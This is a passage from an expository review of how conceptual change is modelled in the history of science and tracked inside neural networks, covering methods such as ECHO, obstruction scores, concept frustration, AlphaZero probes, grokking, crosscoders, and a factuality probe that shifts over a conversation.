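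To model the chemical revolution, Thagard entered eight pieces of evidence, six hypotheses about oxygen and six about phlogiston into a network. The oxygen hypotheses explained seven of the eight pieces, including that a burned body gains exactly the weight of the air it absorbs. The phlogiston hypotheses explained three. The network settled in favour of oxygen and against phlogiston.

One reason a theory may fall all at once is that hypotheses that explain things together support one another, so when one loses activation, the others do too. A single new piece of evidence can therefore have large effects if the two competing theories were closely matched.

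But the result depends heavily on the input, which Thagard took from Lavoisier's own attack on phlogiston. A defender of phlogiston would have drawn up a different list. Joseph Priestley, for instance, heated calx of lead (now called lead oxide) in hydrogen, and found that the gas disappeared and the calx turned into metal. He thought that hydrogen was phlogiston and that the calx had absorbed it. Adding this result and its explanation to the network would have helped the phlogiston theory, though it might still have lost.

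ECHO doesn't generate the concept of oxygen, because Thagard supplied every hypothesis, including those that mention oxygen. Thagard also drew diagrams of Lavoisier's conceptual system at several stages between 1772 and 1789, but these are historical reconstructions, not the program's output. As Bozdag and De Benedetto point out, explanatory coherence compares only conceptual systems that are already complete.

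### Revising concepts by rule

The standard theory of belief revision treats a person's beliefs as a set of sentences. When a new sentence contradicts the set, the person restores consistency while keeping as many old sentences as possible. The theory assumes that the words keep their meanings, so it cannot represent a change of concepts.

Bozdag and De Benedetto apply a similar procedure to the links between concepts. Consistency now means that the concepts form a hierarchy with a single top, in which no concept belongs to two separate branches.

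Suppose that in someone's conceptual system *animal* is at the top, *fish* and *mammal* are below it, and *orca* is below *fish*. The person then learns that orcas are mammals. The revision takes four steps:

1. Add the link from *orca* to *mammal*, along with any links that follow from it.
2. Check the result. *Orca* is now below both *fish* and *mammal*, and neither of these is a kind of the other, so this is not a proper hierarchy.
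3. Find the largest parts that are proper hierarchies. There are two, one without the link from *orca* to *fish* and one without the link from *orca* to *mammal*.
4. Keep the part that contains the new information, so that *orca* is below *mammal* only.

If several parts are equally good, the procedure keeps what they have in common and repeats the check.

The procedure can keep rules that no longer apply. If the person also believed that fish have gills, the earlier system would contain the rule that orcas have gills. The definitions require each kind to inherit the rules of the kinds above it, but they don't require it to lose those rules when it moves. The revised system would therefore still include the rule that orcas have gills, unless someone removed it separately.

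Revising a hierarchy can also remove too much. In one of Bozdag and De Benedetto's examples, someone who classes orcas as whales and whales as mammals accepts that orcas are fish. The link between whales and mammals is then removed too, although nothing contradicts it, because the hierarchy is allowed only one top category. They compare this with Kuhn's observation that scientific revolutions often lose knowledge, and suggest that a milder version could allow several separate hierarchies. The comparison seems generous, since the link is lost because of a formal requirement, not because there is any reason to doubt that whales are mammals.

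Logicians can also represent a concept as the set of possible things it applies to. This helps explain how a change could make some old statements impossible to translate. Imagine a language whose only terms are "planet" and "clears its orbit". Its speakers can distinguish Pluto, a planet that doesn't clear its orbit, from an asteroid, which is not a planet and doesn't clear its orbit either. If astronomers then restrict "planet" to bodies that clear their orbits, both objects get the same description. Speakers now need a new term, such as "dwarf planet", to express the old distinction.

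In all these models, the change begins when new information arrives from outside. The models leave out the evidence that would persuade anyone to accept that information, and they don't generate concepts. In Bozdag and De Benedetto's model, a new concept arrives as part of the new information, already linked to other concepts, and comes from a fixed stock of possible concepts.

### Testing whether an old framework still fits

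A scientist usually has to decide whether to change a framework before knowing what will replace it. An old law that makes bad predictions in a new situation may need only a correction, or it may need new concepts. *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents* (Olivieri and Hernández, May 2026) proposes a test to tell these cases apart. In the paper's terms, a deformation is a correction within the old framework, and an extension adds something the framework lacked, such as a new basic quantity or constraint.

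One of their examples is the addition of velocities. If you walk forward at speed *v* on a train that moves at speed *u*, your speed relative to the ground is *u* + *v* in the physics of Galileo and Newton. In special relativity it is

*w* = (*u* + *v*) / (1 + *uv*/*c*²)

where *c* is the speed of light. At 1% of the speed of light, the two laws almost agree. Adding 0.01*c* to 0.01*c* gives 0.02*c* under the old law and 0.019998*c* under the new one. But 0.5*c* plus 0.5*c* gives 1.0*c* under the old law and only 0.8*c* under the new one. Someone who had measured only slow objects would have no reason to doubt the old law.

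The test divides the data into regimes, or ranges of conditions. The source regime is where the old law works, here at low speeds. The target regime covers speeds much closer to that of light, and the overlap regime covers the speeds in between. A fourth set of data is kept for validation and is not used to choose between candidates.

The central idea comes from sheaf theory, a branch of mathematics that studies when local descriptions combine into a global one. The researchers fit each candidate law separately to the source data and the target data, then compare the two versions' predictions where the source and target overlap.

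Suppose someone tries to save the old law by writing *w* = *k*(*u* + *v*), where *k* is an adjustable number. The low-speed result above requires *k* = 0.9999, and the high-speed result requires *k* = 0.8. Each version fits its own regime perfectly, but for 0.2*c* plus 0.2*c*, the first predicts 0.400*c* and the second predicts 0.320*c*, so they can't both belong to one law. The relativistic law has no adjustable number and gives a single prediction, 0.385*c*.

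Olivieri and Hernández combine this comparison with other measures into a single obstruction score, where lower is better:

Obstruction = *R*ₛ + *R*ₒ + 1.5*R*ₜ + 1.5*G* + 2*C* + 1.5*L* + 0.25*K*

- *R*ₛ, *R*ₒ and *R*ₜ are the errors in the source, overlap and target regimes.
- *G* is the disagreement between the two fitted versions in the overlap.
- *C* measures violations of constraints, such as the rule that nothing exceeds the speed of light.
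- *L* is a penalty for failing to reproduce the old law where the old law works.
- *K* is the cost of changing the framework. It is 0 for no change, usually 0.4 to 0.6 for a deformation, and about 1.5 to 1.7 for the correct extensions.

An extension can therefore score best only if it improves the rest of the score by enough to offset its extra penalty. The table gives scores for three cases in which the correct answer was an extension. The last row is Planck's law of heat radiation, which added the idea that energy comes in discrete amounts.

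| Change | Old law | A rejected repair | Correct extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition of velocities, Galileo to Einstein | 3.870 | 0.771 | 0.401 |
| Kinetic energy, Newton to Einstein | 11.315 | 6.894 | 0.389 |
| Heat radiation, Rayleigh and Jeans to Planck | 10.334 | 4.742 | 0.990 |

For velocities, the penalty for the extension contributes about 0.4, which is nearly the whole score of the relativistic law. The rejected repair, a polynomial correction to the old law, fitted fairly well but did worse than the relativistic law on the overlap, the constraints and the low-speed limit.

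The full benchmark has 30 problems, five from each of six families. Three families require an extension. In the other three, a deformation is enough; the ideal gas law, for example, needs only a correction at high density. Each problem offers three to five candidates. The intended candidate had the lowest (best) score in 27 of the 30 problems, and the lowest-scoring candidate was of the right type, deformation or extension, in all 30. The mistakes were mostly in noisy versions of the gas problem, where a simpler correction scored better than the intended one.

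A much simpler method did nearly as well. Choosing the candidate that best fits the target data also found the intended candidate in 27 problems, and got the type right in 27. The elaborate score therefore got the type right in three more problems but found no more exact answers. Leaving out the comparison in the overlap raised the number of exact answers to 29, although one answer was then of the wrong type. Olivieri and Hernández reply that the score is meant to show why a candidate wins, not just to pick the winner. That is reasonable, but 30 problems from six families are too few to show that the extra terms matter much in general.

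The constraints may also contain part of the answer. A physicist in 1880 wouldn't have penalised a law for allowing faster-than-light speeds, because that limit belongs to the new theory. This matters little in practice, since removing the constraint term did not change the results. The tests also included wrong extensions with the same penalty as the right ones. None of these was selected, so the method does not simply favour flexible laws.

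The test only chooses among the candidates it is given. Olivieri and Hernández put the relativistic law on the list themselves and labelled it as an extension. A physicist who had only the old law and a few poor corrections would learn from the high scores that something was wrong, but not what to add. The program-search model of counting does assemble its own candidates, but from parts its designers supplied.

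### Hidden concepts that strain the known ones

*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs that a set of concepts is missing one. It gives the example of flat-earthers who describe every location by its distances from the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. But someone who goes underground can get closer to both, because the two distances, measured along a sphere of radius *r*, add up to π*r*, which shrinks as *r* does. The flat-earthers have no concept of depth, so their two familiar concepts seem to behave inconsistently.

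The researchers apply this idea to neural networks. In a concept bottleneck model, people choose a list of concepts, and the network has to estimate them from its input and base its answer on them alone. A doctor could then check which concepts led to a diagnosis. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into features without such a list. The method compares the directions that stand for the chosen concepts with the features the autoencoder finds.

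Two known concepts and a feature are frustrated if the signs of their similarities conflict. Suppose the similarity between the known concepts is −0.6, and their similarities to the feature are −0.5 and −0.4. The last two multiply to +0.2, which suggests that the known concepts should go together, but they oppose each other. The strength of the frustration is then 0.2. When calculating these similarities, the method gives more weight to directions in the activations that affect a classifier's answer, especially when the classifier is unsure.

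A hidden concept can also make a bottleneck model less accurate. In a simple case of the researchers' mathematical model, a yes-or-no answer depends equally on one known and one hidden concept. If the two are unrelated, the best possible accuracy from the known concept alone is 75%. Let *b* be the amount by which the hidden concept tends to rise when the known one rises by 1. The accuracy is then

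½ + arctan(1 + *b*)/π

for any *b* above −1. It is about 81% when *b* = 0.5 and 65% when *b* = −0.5, because the hidden concept then partly cancels the effect of the known one. In 600 artificial datasets, frustration made bottleneck models less accurate, but it didn't make the task harder for ordinary networks that were free to use everything in the activations.

Parisini and colleagues also tried two real tasks. One was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which tend to exclude each other, and the missing concept was sentiment intensity, which rises with both. The other task was to tell photographs of gulls from photographs of terns, with wing pattern as the missing concept. In both tasks, frustration between the two known concepts fell when the researchers added the missing one. Ordinary geometric similarity, which ignores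 the task, showed no such difference.

This is fairly weak evidence. The *p*-value was 0.0488 in both tasks, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and it came from ten training runs that shared much of their data. The researchers had also picked sets of concepts they already knew to be frustrated. A stronger test would start with an incomplete list of concepts and see whether the method led people to a useful one that nobody had in mind.

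Frustration also isn't a logical contradiction. Three quantities can have conflicting correlations without anything being wrong with our concepts of them. People who have never thought about the intensity of sentiment may understand positive and negative sentiment well, and for them learning that concept could simply be enrichment. In the bottleneck models, though, adding it did change how the networks represented positive and negative sentiment.

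This method comes closer than the obstruction test to generating a concept, because it can pick out the autoencoder feature that causes the most frustration. Someone would still have to work out what the feature stands for. In the tests on real data, the researchers supplied the missing concept themselves.

### Looking for revolutions in the literature

In *Geometric Signatures of Conceptual Reorganization*, Ntounis, Schwartzman and colleagues (2026) study whole fields of research. They use a language model to turn each paper into an embedding, a list of numbers that places papers on similar topics close together. They describe ten concepts for each field and assign each paper to the concept it matches best, leaving out unclear cases. They represent a concept in a given period by the average position of its papers from that period.

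One method measures the importance of a concept by removing its papers and calculating how much the arrangement of the remaining concepts changes. If the concept reorganised the field, removing it should make more difference after a certain year than before it. The measure, *D*, is the average effect after that year minus the average effect before it, divided by the typical year-to-year variation. The method tries many possible years and uses the one that gives the strongest result.

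For special relativity, *D* was 7.61, six times the value for the next concept. Removing the same number of papers at random, 5,000 times, never had as extreme an effect. But the measure placed the change in 1902, three years before Einstein published the theory. Ntounis and colleagues say they measure when a concept begins to organise a field, not when someone invents it. That would explain a date after the theory's publication, but not one before it.

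A likely reason for the early date is that the method combines each year with the two years on either side. The relativity papers included one from 1904 by Emil Cohn, who had a different theory of electrodynamics in moving bodies. Without this paper, *D* falls to 2.43. Einstein's 1905 paper is in the collection, but the method did not assign it to relativity or any other concept. Of the 2,314 papers, it assigned only 62 to any concept, including 16 to relativity.

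The other four cases are weaker. The Higgs mechanism, which explains how some elementary particles get their mass, had the highest *D*, at 14.57, but only because the method had wrongly assigned a 1956 paper about time in cosmology to the Higgs concept. It was the only such paper in the early years, so the effect of removing the concept hardly varied from year to year, and dividing by this tiny variation made *D* very large. Without the paper, *D* drops to 1.24 and the Higgs mechanism ranks eighth. Ntounis and colleagues found this error themselves and don't count the case as support.

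Gödel's incompleteness theorems and deep learning came first among the ten concepts tested, and the attention mechanism used in today's language models came fourth. However, testing ten concepts over many possible years will produce some large values by chance. When the researchers corrected for this, none of these three results was statistically significant. The result for relativity remained significant, but its rank depended on the language model used. Relativity came first with four of the five models tested and ninth with the other.

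The researchers wrote all ten descriptions for each field knowing which one historians consider revolutionary, so the method doesn't generate concepts. They also set the threshold for assigning papers by looking at the results for that concept, which may have favoured it. The language models learned from modern text, so they may place papers from 1900 according to what people have since written about relativity. Ntounis and colleagues suggest training models only on texts from before a chosen date, which would remove this last problem.

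## How are new concepts tracked while a neural network is trained?

Researchers can save a copy of a neural network, called a checkpoint, every few hundred training steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) and test each copy as often as they like without changing it. Historians, by contrast, have to work with the texts that survive, and psychologists can't question a child every day without teaching the child something. But a checkpoint is a long list of numbers, most of which are different at the next checkpoint. To tell when a feature appeared, changed its meaning or disappeared, researchers have to find it at one checkpoint and recognise it at the next.

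### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves. It was trained without human games, which makes it a good test of whether a network will arrive at human concepts by itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for such concepts at checkpoints spread over a million training steps.

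They treated a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a chess position. A simple one gives 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others were scores from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, for things like king safety. For each concept, layer and checkpoint, they trained a separate linear probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on new positions. They trained all the probes for a concept in the same way on the same positions, so if accuracy changed between checkpoints, the network must have changed.

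For scores, a probe's accuracy is given as *r*², which is 0 for a probe that always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect probe. Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position was very hard to read from the network during the first 16,000 training steps. By 64,000 steps, *r*² was above 0.75 in the middle layers. Accuracy for many other concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps.

McGrath and colleagues also checked which of Stockfish's concepts best predicted AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. Material, meaning the pieces each side has left, helped predict it from about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility did from about 32,000. Before seeing the other results, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik studied games between checkpoints and described a similar order. He thought that the 16,000-step version often lost because it misjudged exchanges of pieces,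 and that the 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step version mainly because it understood king safety better.

A fall in probe accuracy is harder to interpret. After about 100,000 steps, probes in the later layers became worse at predicting Stockfish's score for material imbalance. AlphaZero might have stopped using this information in those layers, or started to encode it in a way that a linear probe can't detect. It might also have developed a way of evaluating imbalance that differs from Stockfish's, which would fit earlier analyses of how it plays.

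Probes also find only the concepts that someone has listed. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) used AlphaZero's training history to look for unlisted concepts, and grandmasters then tried to learn some of them.

### From memorised answers to a general method

If a network is small enough, researchers can sometimes work out the whole method it uses to produce its answers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

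The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on pairs it hadn't been trained on. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it rapidly became almost perfect on those too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

The method the network ended up with is like adding on a clock with 113 hours. To add 20 to 100, start at hour 100 and move forward 20 hours, which takes you past the top of the clock to hour 7. The network represents positions on the clock by sines and cosines, and scores each possible answer *c* to *a* + *b* by

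cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

where *k* is the frequency, or how fast the clock's hand turns. The network adds up these scores for five different frequencies. The right answer gets the highest possible score at every frequency, while a wrong answer that does well at one frequency usually does badly at another.

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could look for them at earlier checkpoints. They used two versions of the loss, a measure of how wrong a network's predictions are. The restricted loss is calculated with only the five frequencies kept in the output, so it falls as the clock method improves. The excluded loss is calculated on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. Removing them would hardly affect a network that had only memorised the answers, but one that relied on the clock method would do much worse.

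Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, although the network's performance hardly changed. So the general method was forming long before it improved the network's answers. Performance improved suddenly when training removed what was left of the memorised answers. This happened because weight decay constantly pushes the network towards smaller weights, and the clock method can work with smaller weights than a long list of answers needs.

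This is good evidence that a sudden change in behaviour can have a gradual cause. But the measure would not have helped anyone predict the change, because Nanda and colleagues first had to find the frequencies in the finished network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such research, measures of this kind typically have this limitation.

The same review describes a later theory, by Vikrant Varma and others, that treats grokking as a competition between methods, in which training favours whichever method gives good answers with smaller weights. They correctly predicted that a network could also lose a general method if it continued training on too few examples. The delay in grokking also depends on the size of the network. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok* (2026) reports that fewer sizes grok consistently as the prime number in the task gets larger. With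 193, 197 or 199 in place of 113, no tested size showed a delay in all ten training runs. So a network can learn a general method without a long period of memorisation first.

It is less clear what grokking would mean in a large language model. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining* (2025) notes that these models usually see each piece of text about once, and are tested on tasks very different from the one they are trained on. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, addressed this by dividing grammar questions according to whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. In five of the six grammatical patterns that suited their method, small language models reached 80% accuracy sooner on the phrases they had seen. However, phrases that appear in training text are probably more ordinary than those that don't, which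 may also have made them easier for the models.

### One dictionary for many checkpoints

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each set of activations from a few of them, so researchers can use it without a list of concepts or knowledge of the network's methods. But if they fit a separate autoencoder to each checkpoint, feature 500 in one dictionary will be unrelated to feature 500 in the next, and some features may have no counterpart.

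A crosscoder avoids this problem by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. Jack Lindsey and others introduced crosscoders in 2024 to compare the layers of a network and to compare different models. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used them to follow language models through training. The method has three steps:

1. Run the same text through every checkpoint and record the activations at one layer. Call the activations at checkpoint *c* **x**ᶜ.
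2. Multiply each checkpoint's activations by that checkpoint's own encoder, a table of weights *E*ᶜ. Add the results together with a constant **b**, and replace negative numbers by zero. This gives **f** = ReLU(Σ *E*ᶜ**x**ᶜ + **b**), a single list of feature strengths that all the checkpoints share.
3. Rebuild the activations of each checkpoint from this shared code, using that checkpoint's own decoder *D*ᶜ and constant **d**ᶜ, so that the reconstruction is **y**ᶜ = *D*ᶜ**f** + **d**ᶜ.

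Each feature therefore has one strength for a given word in a text, but a separate direction at each checkpoint. Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to minimise

*L* = Σ ‖**x**ᶜ − **y**ᶜ‖² + Σ *f*ᵢ‖*D*ᵢᶜ‖

where the first sum is over checkpoints and the second is over checkpoints and features. The first sum measures how badly the crosscoder rebuilds the activations. The second is a charge for using features, and depends on a feature's strength *f*ᵢ and on the length, or norm, of its direction *D*ᵢᶜ. If a feature doesn't help to rebuild the activations at some checkpoint, the crosscoder can avoid the charge by shrinking the feature's direction there to almost nothing. The norm therefore shows how strongly a feature is present at each checkpoint.

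Researchers compare a feature across two checkpoints using its relative decoder norm, which is its decoder norm at the second checkpoint divided by the sum of its decoder norms at both. If a feature has norms of 0.2 and 0.8, its relative decoder norm is 0.8/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.8, so it is much stronger at the second checkpoint. A value near 0 means the feature has nearly disappeared by the second checkpoint, and 0.5 means it is equally strong at both.

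A feature can change even when the value is 0.5, because two directions of the same length can be at right angles. A change of meaning is even harder to see, because the checkpoints share one code and a feature therefore has to respond to the same words at all of them. If a network started with a single feature for both heat and temperature and later had a separate feature for each, a crosscoder would probably show one feature fading and two others growing. It would show the same if the network had dropped one concept and learned two unrelated ones, so someone would have to compare the texts that activate each feature to tell the two cases apart.

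### Testing whether a feature matters

A crosscoder finds features that help rebuild a network's activations, but the network may not use some of them. Researchers can test this by ablation, which means setting a feature to zero and seeing how the network's output changes.

Bayazit and colleagues studied how much individual features contribute to subject–verb agreement at different checkpoints during training. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is". Suppose it gives "are" a probability of 0.6 and "is" a probability of 0.2, and that both become 0.3 when a certain feature is removed. The difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities falls from ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 to 0, so the feature's effect is 1.10. Removing thousands of features one by one at every checkpoint would take a long time, so they estimated most effects by attribution, which uses the rate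 at which the output changes as a feature is turned down.

They then calculated each checkpoint's share of each feature's effect. This table shows four features of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, after it had been trained on 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
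| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", usually as a noun | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

These shares don't show whether a feature helps or harms. A feature that led to right answers at one checkpoint and wrong ones at another could have a share of 0.5 at each. The row for "man" shows a risk of using few checkpoints. Comparing only the first and last would suggest that this feature kept its role throughout, although it hardly mattered in between.

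Ablation can show that a network's output depends on a direction, but not that the direction represents the concept it is labelled with. Removing a feature may also produce activations that never occur in normal use, and the network's response may then be weak evidence of how it usually works.

### From word fragments to grammar

Bayazit and colleagues studied three models with about a billion weights each. They chose checkpoints where performance or activations changed a lot, and always included the last one. Pythia's accuracy on grammatical agreement rose from chance, about 50%, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. At first the model relied mostly on features for particular words and fragments. Broader grammatical features became more important later, and continued to do so long after accuracy levelled off. The researchers found a similar but slower trend in OLMo,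 which they followed up to 3 trillion tokens.

Early in the training of BLOOM, a multilingual model, many features responded to only one language, such as one that picked out the main verb in English sentences. Later checkpoints had more features that worked across languages, including one for relative pronouns such as "who" and the Spanish "que". By the end of training, languages written in the Latin script shared many of their most important features for grammatical agreement, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer.

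People labelled each feature by reading the texts that activated it most strongly, and the researchers admit that this is partly subjective. They also found early features generally harder to interpret, so the trend from fragments to grammar could partly reflect later features being easier to label.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used many more checkpoints. The Pythia models each have 154 public checkpoints between step 0 and step 143,000, and they fitted crosscoders to 32 of these for the models with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Some features existed before training because random weights respond more to some words than to others. These features weakened suddenly at around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form at around step 1,000 and usually remained for over 60% of the checkpoints.

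Simple features tended to appear first. Features that respond to the previous word appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help a model continue a sequence from earlier in the text, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. When another language model rated 100 features for complexity, the more complex ones tended to peak later, but the correlation was only moderate (*r* = 0.31).

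Ge and colleagues also studied how features worked together in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns developed first. Features that marked the end of a phrase like "near the desk" came later, and different features contributed most to the answer at different times. Removing a few dozen features disrupted performance, while a few dozen alone were enough to restore most of it.

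Before step 1,000, the models improved a great deal but formed few new features. They learned how common each word is and which words tend to follow which. The researchers therefore divide training into a phase of learning these statistics and a later phase of learning features.

### When the output lags behind

When a concept seems to appear during training depends on which part of the model researchers examine. A language model stores a list of numbers, called a row, for each token in its vocabulary. To produce its answer, it takes the dot product of its final activations with each row, and the token with the largest result gets the highest probability. The table of these rows is called the readout, and the model has to learn it during training too.

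Suppose the final activations after "The keys to the cabinet" are (1, 2), and subtracting the row for "is" from the row for "are" gives (1, −1). The dot product is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, so the model gives "is" a higher probability than "are". If this difference later becomes (1, 1), the dot product is 3 and the model gives "are" the higher probability, even though its activations are the same. Anyone who looked only at the answers would think the model had just learned to tell singular from plural.

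He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, used a probe on the activations of the largest Pythia model they studied. At training step 512, the probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural, but the model's own answers were still no better than chance.

To track changes in the readout itself, they fitted a crosscoder to its rows at 32 checkpoints of each of four models. This requires no text, because the rows are part of the weights. In all three Pythia models, the readout changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600 (0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training). Around this time, the rows of the smallest model also began to reflect categories of meaning, such as words for animals. A probe on these rows started at chance, but by step 1,000 it could identify all 35 categories to some extent. In the fourth model, OLMo-2-7B, the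 readout also changed most near the beginning, but not clearly more than expected by chance.

They then trained small models that differed in how fast the readout learned. When the readout learned faster, its features peaked earlier and the models' answers caught up with their activations sooner, but the final models performed almost equally well. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of existing checkpoints, because the researchers changed the suspected cause. But they trained only one model at each speed, and each had just 31 million weights.

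He and colleagues also found that the choice of checkpoints can affect how many features seem to disappear. In Pythia-1B, 24% of readout features seemed to peak early and then decay, but only 0.02% did when the researchers left out the checkpoints before step 256.

### Stages without features

Some researchers look for stages of training without identifying any features. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, measured how freely a network's weights can vary without making its predictions worse.

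The possible settings of a network's weights are like places on a map, with the loss as the height. Around a low point, let *V*(*ε*) be the size of the region where the loss is within *ε* of the minimum. As *ε* gets smaller, this region shrinks roughly in proportion to *ε*^*λ*, where the exponent *λ* is the local learning coefficient. For a network with one weight *w* and a loss of *w*², the region runs from −√*ε* to √*ε*, so *λ* is ½. If the loss is *w*⁴, the valley is flatter and *λ* is ¼. Making *ε* 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first region by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10. A low coefficient means the weights can change in many ways without affecting the loss much, which roughly means the network's solution is simple.

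No one can calculate *λ* exactly for a transformer, so Hoogland and colleagues estimated it by making many small random changes to a checkpoint's weights and measuring the average rise in loss.

They expected stages because of a result about Bayesian learners, which weigh up all possible settings of the weights in light of the data. After *n* examples, such a learner approximately prefers the region with the lowest value of

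*nℓ* + *λ* ln *n*

where *ℓ* is the average loss there. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and *λ* = 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and *λ* = 30. After 10,000 examples, the complex solution saves 100 on the first term but costs 184 more on the second, so the simple one wins. After 40,000 examples it saves 400 and costs only 212 more, so the learner has switched. The model of children learning to count changed suddenly for a similar reason, when the evidence finally outweighed a fixed penalty for recursion.

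Ordinary training is not Bayesian, though, and nobody knows how far the theory applies to it. The coefficient is also strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a network mid-training hasn't reached. The best argument for the method is that the stages it identifies match other changes in the network.

Hoogland and colleagues placed a boundary between stages wherever the estimated coefficient briefly levelled off. In a language model with about 3 million weights, they found five stages. The model first learned which tokens often follow each other, then longer common sequences. In the third stage it developed parts that look back at the previous token, and in the fourth it developed parts that continue repeated sequences. A second network, trained on simple prediction problems, first learned the best single answer regardless of the examples it was given, and later learned to use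 those examples.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) notes that nobody has worked out what mainly changed in the language model's fifth stage. Researchers can use the method to learn when to look for a change, including one they haven't thought of, but they need other methods to find out what changed.

*Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) instead measures the number of directions in which neighbouring activations vary. In Pythia, this number changed most between training steps 512 and 8,000. Its relationship to the grammar of the text also formed early and was then "refined rather than reorganized completely".

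### Reorganisation or addition?

Much of Pythia's early change happens at about the same time. One training step covers about 2 million tokens, so its rapid improvement on subject–verb agreement falls roughly between steps 64 and 2,000. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) finds that Pythia models learn correct word forms quickly, then level off somewhere between 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, or steps 500 to 5,000. The readout also changes and most features form within the same period. Such different methods are unlikely to agree by accident, although the models all come from one family with very similar training.

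Although a lot changes at once early in Pythia's training, this looks more like a conceptual system forming for the first time than one system replacing another. Before this period the networks had little more than random features and statistics about words, whereas a child who separates weight from density already has a concept of weight that works fairly well.

Ge and colleagues report a more dramatic change. At around step 1,000, most features turned almost at right angles to their earlier directions. This could be reorganisation, but all the features could also have turned together without any change in how they relate to one another, just as rotating a map changes each town's direction from the centre but not the distances between towns. The researchers compared each feature only with its own earlier direction, so they couldn't distinguish these cases. A better test would compare the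 angles between pairs of features before and after the turn.

The evidence mostly suggests that networks add and refine concepts later in training. New grammatical features appear, while older ones tend to persist and their directions change only gradually. BLOOM may be an exception, because its features for separate languages seem to be replaced by shared ones, which resembles coalescence. But BLOOM might have learned the shared features separately and then relied less on the old ones. Carey's notion of coalescence requires the original concepts themselves to change, and it is hard to tell from a crosscoder whether they did.

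Grokking is the best case for reorganisation. The network first memorises many separate answers, then arranges the numbers around circles, so that the relations among them determine every sum. The memorised answers also disappear, whereas adults who have learned science still seem to be slowed down by their childhood ideas. But a list of memorised answers is hardly a conceptual system, so the network may be more like a child who learns to recite the number words before learning what they mean than like Black, who had to take apart a concept that other chemists were already using.

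A closer parallel to Black would be a network that first used one feature successfully for two kinds of question and later used a different feature for each. Ablation could test for this. Removing the single feature at the early checkpoint should harm answers to both kinds of question, while removing either new feature at the later checkpoint should harm answers to only one kind.

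## Can a language model's concepts shift during a conversation?

A language model's activations can change during a conversation even though its weights stay fixed, because components called attention heads copy information from earlier words to the word the model is processing. If a user mentions a new phone called the Strawberry, attention heads can carry information about it to every later "strawberry", so the activations for that word will differ from those in a jam recipe.

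Models handle any ambiguous word this way, so it needn't involve conceptual change. But two lines of research suggest that larger shifts can also happen. In one, a model's internal distinction between fact and falsehood reverses for some topics as a conversation goes on. In the other, a model's internal representations of familiar words become arranged like a map that exists only in the prompt.

### A probe for factuality

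Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the first effect in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly using Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They had a language model write yes/no questions, then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. This balanced the correct answers, so a probe could not do well just by distinguishing "yes" from "no".

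The researchers gave Gemma each question twice, followed once by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activations at the answer. This shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it wouldn't give. Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and others were about the topic of a particular conversation. They trained a probe on 90% of the generic questions to tell factual answers from non-factual ones.

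The first version of this probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones when the researchers inserted a short exchange before the questions. In the exchange, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave wrong answers, for instance that the Fortune 500 companies are all based in Antarctica. The probe may have learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers then trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day exchange, still labelling each answer by whether it was really true. This probe had to rely on a feature that stayed the same when the expected answers were reversed.

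The precaution makes the later results more convincing, but a probe that passes the opposite-day test can still depend on other confounding factors, such as which character the model is playing.

To summarise the probe's scores, Lampinen and colleagues calculated a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(*q*, *a*⁺) − φ(*q*, *a*⁻)]

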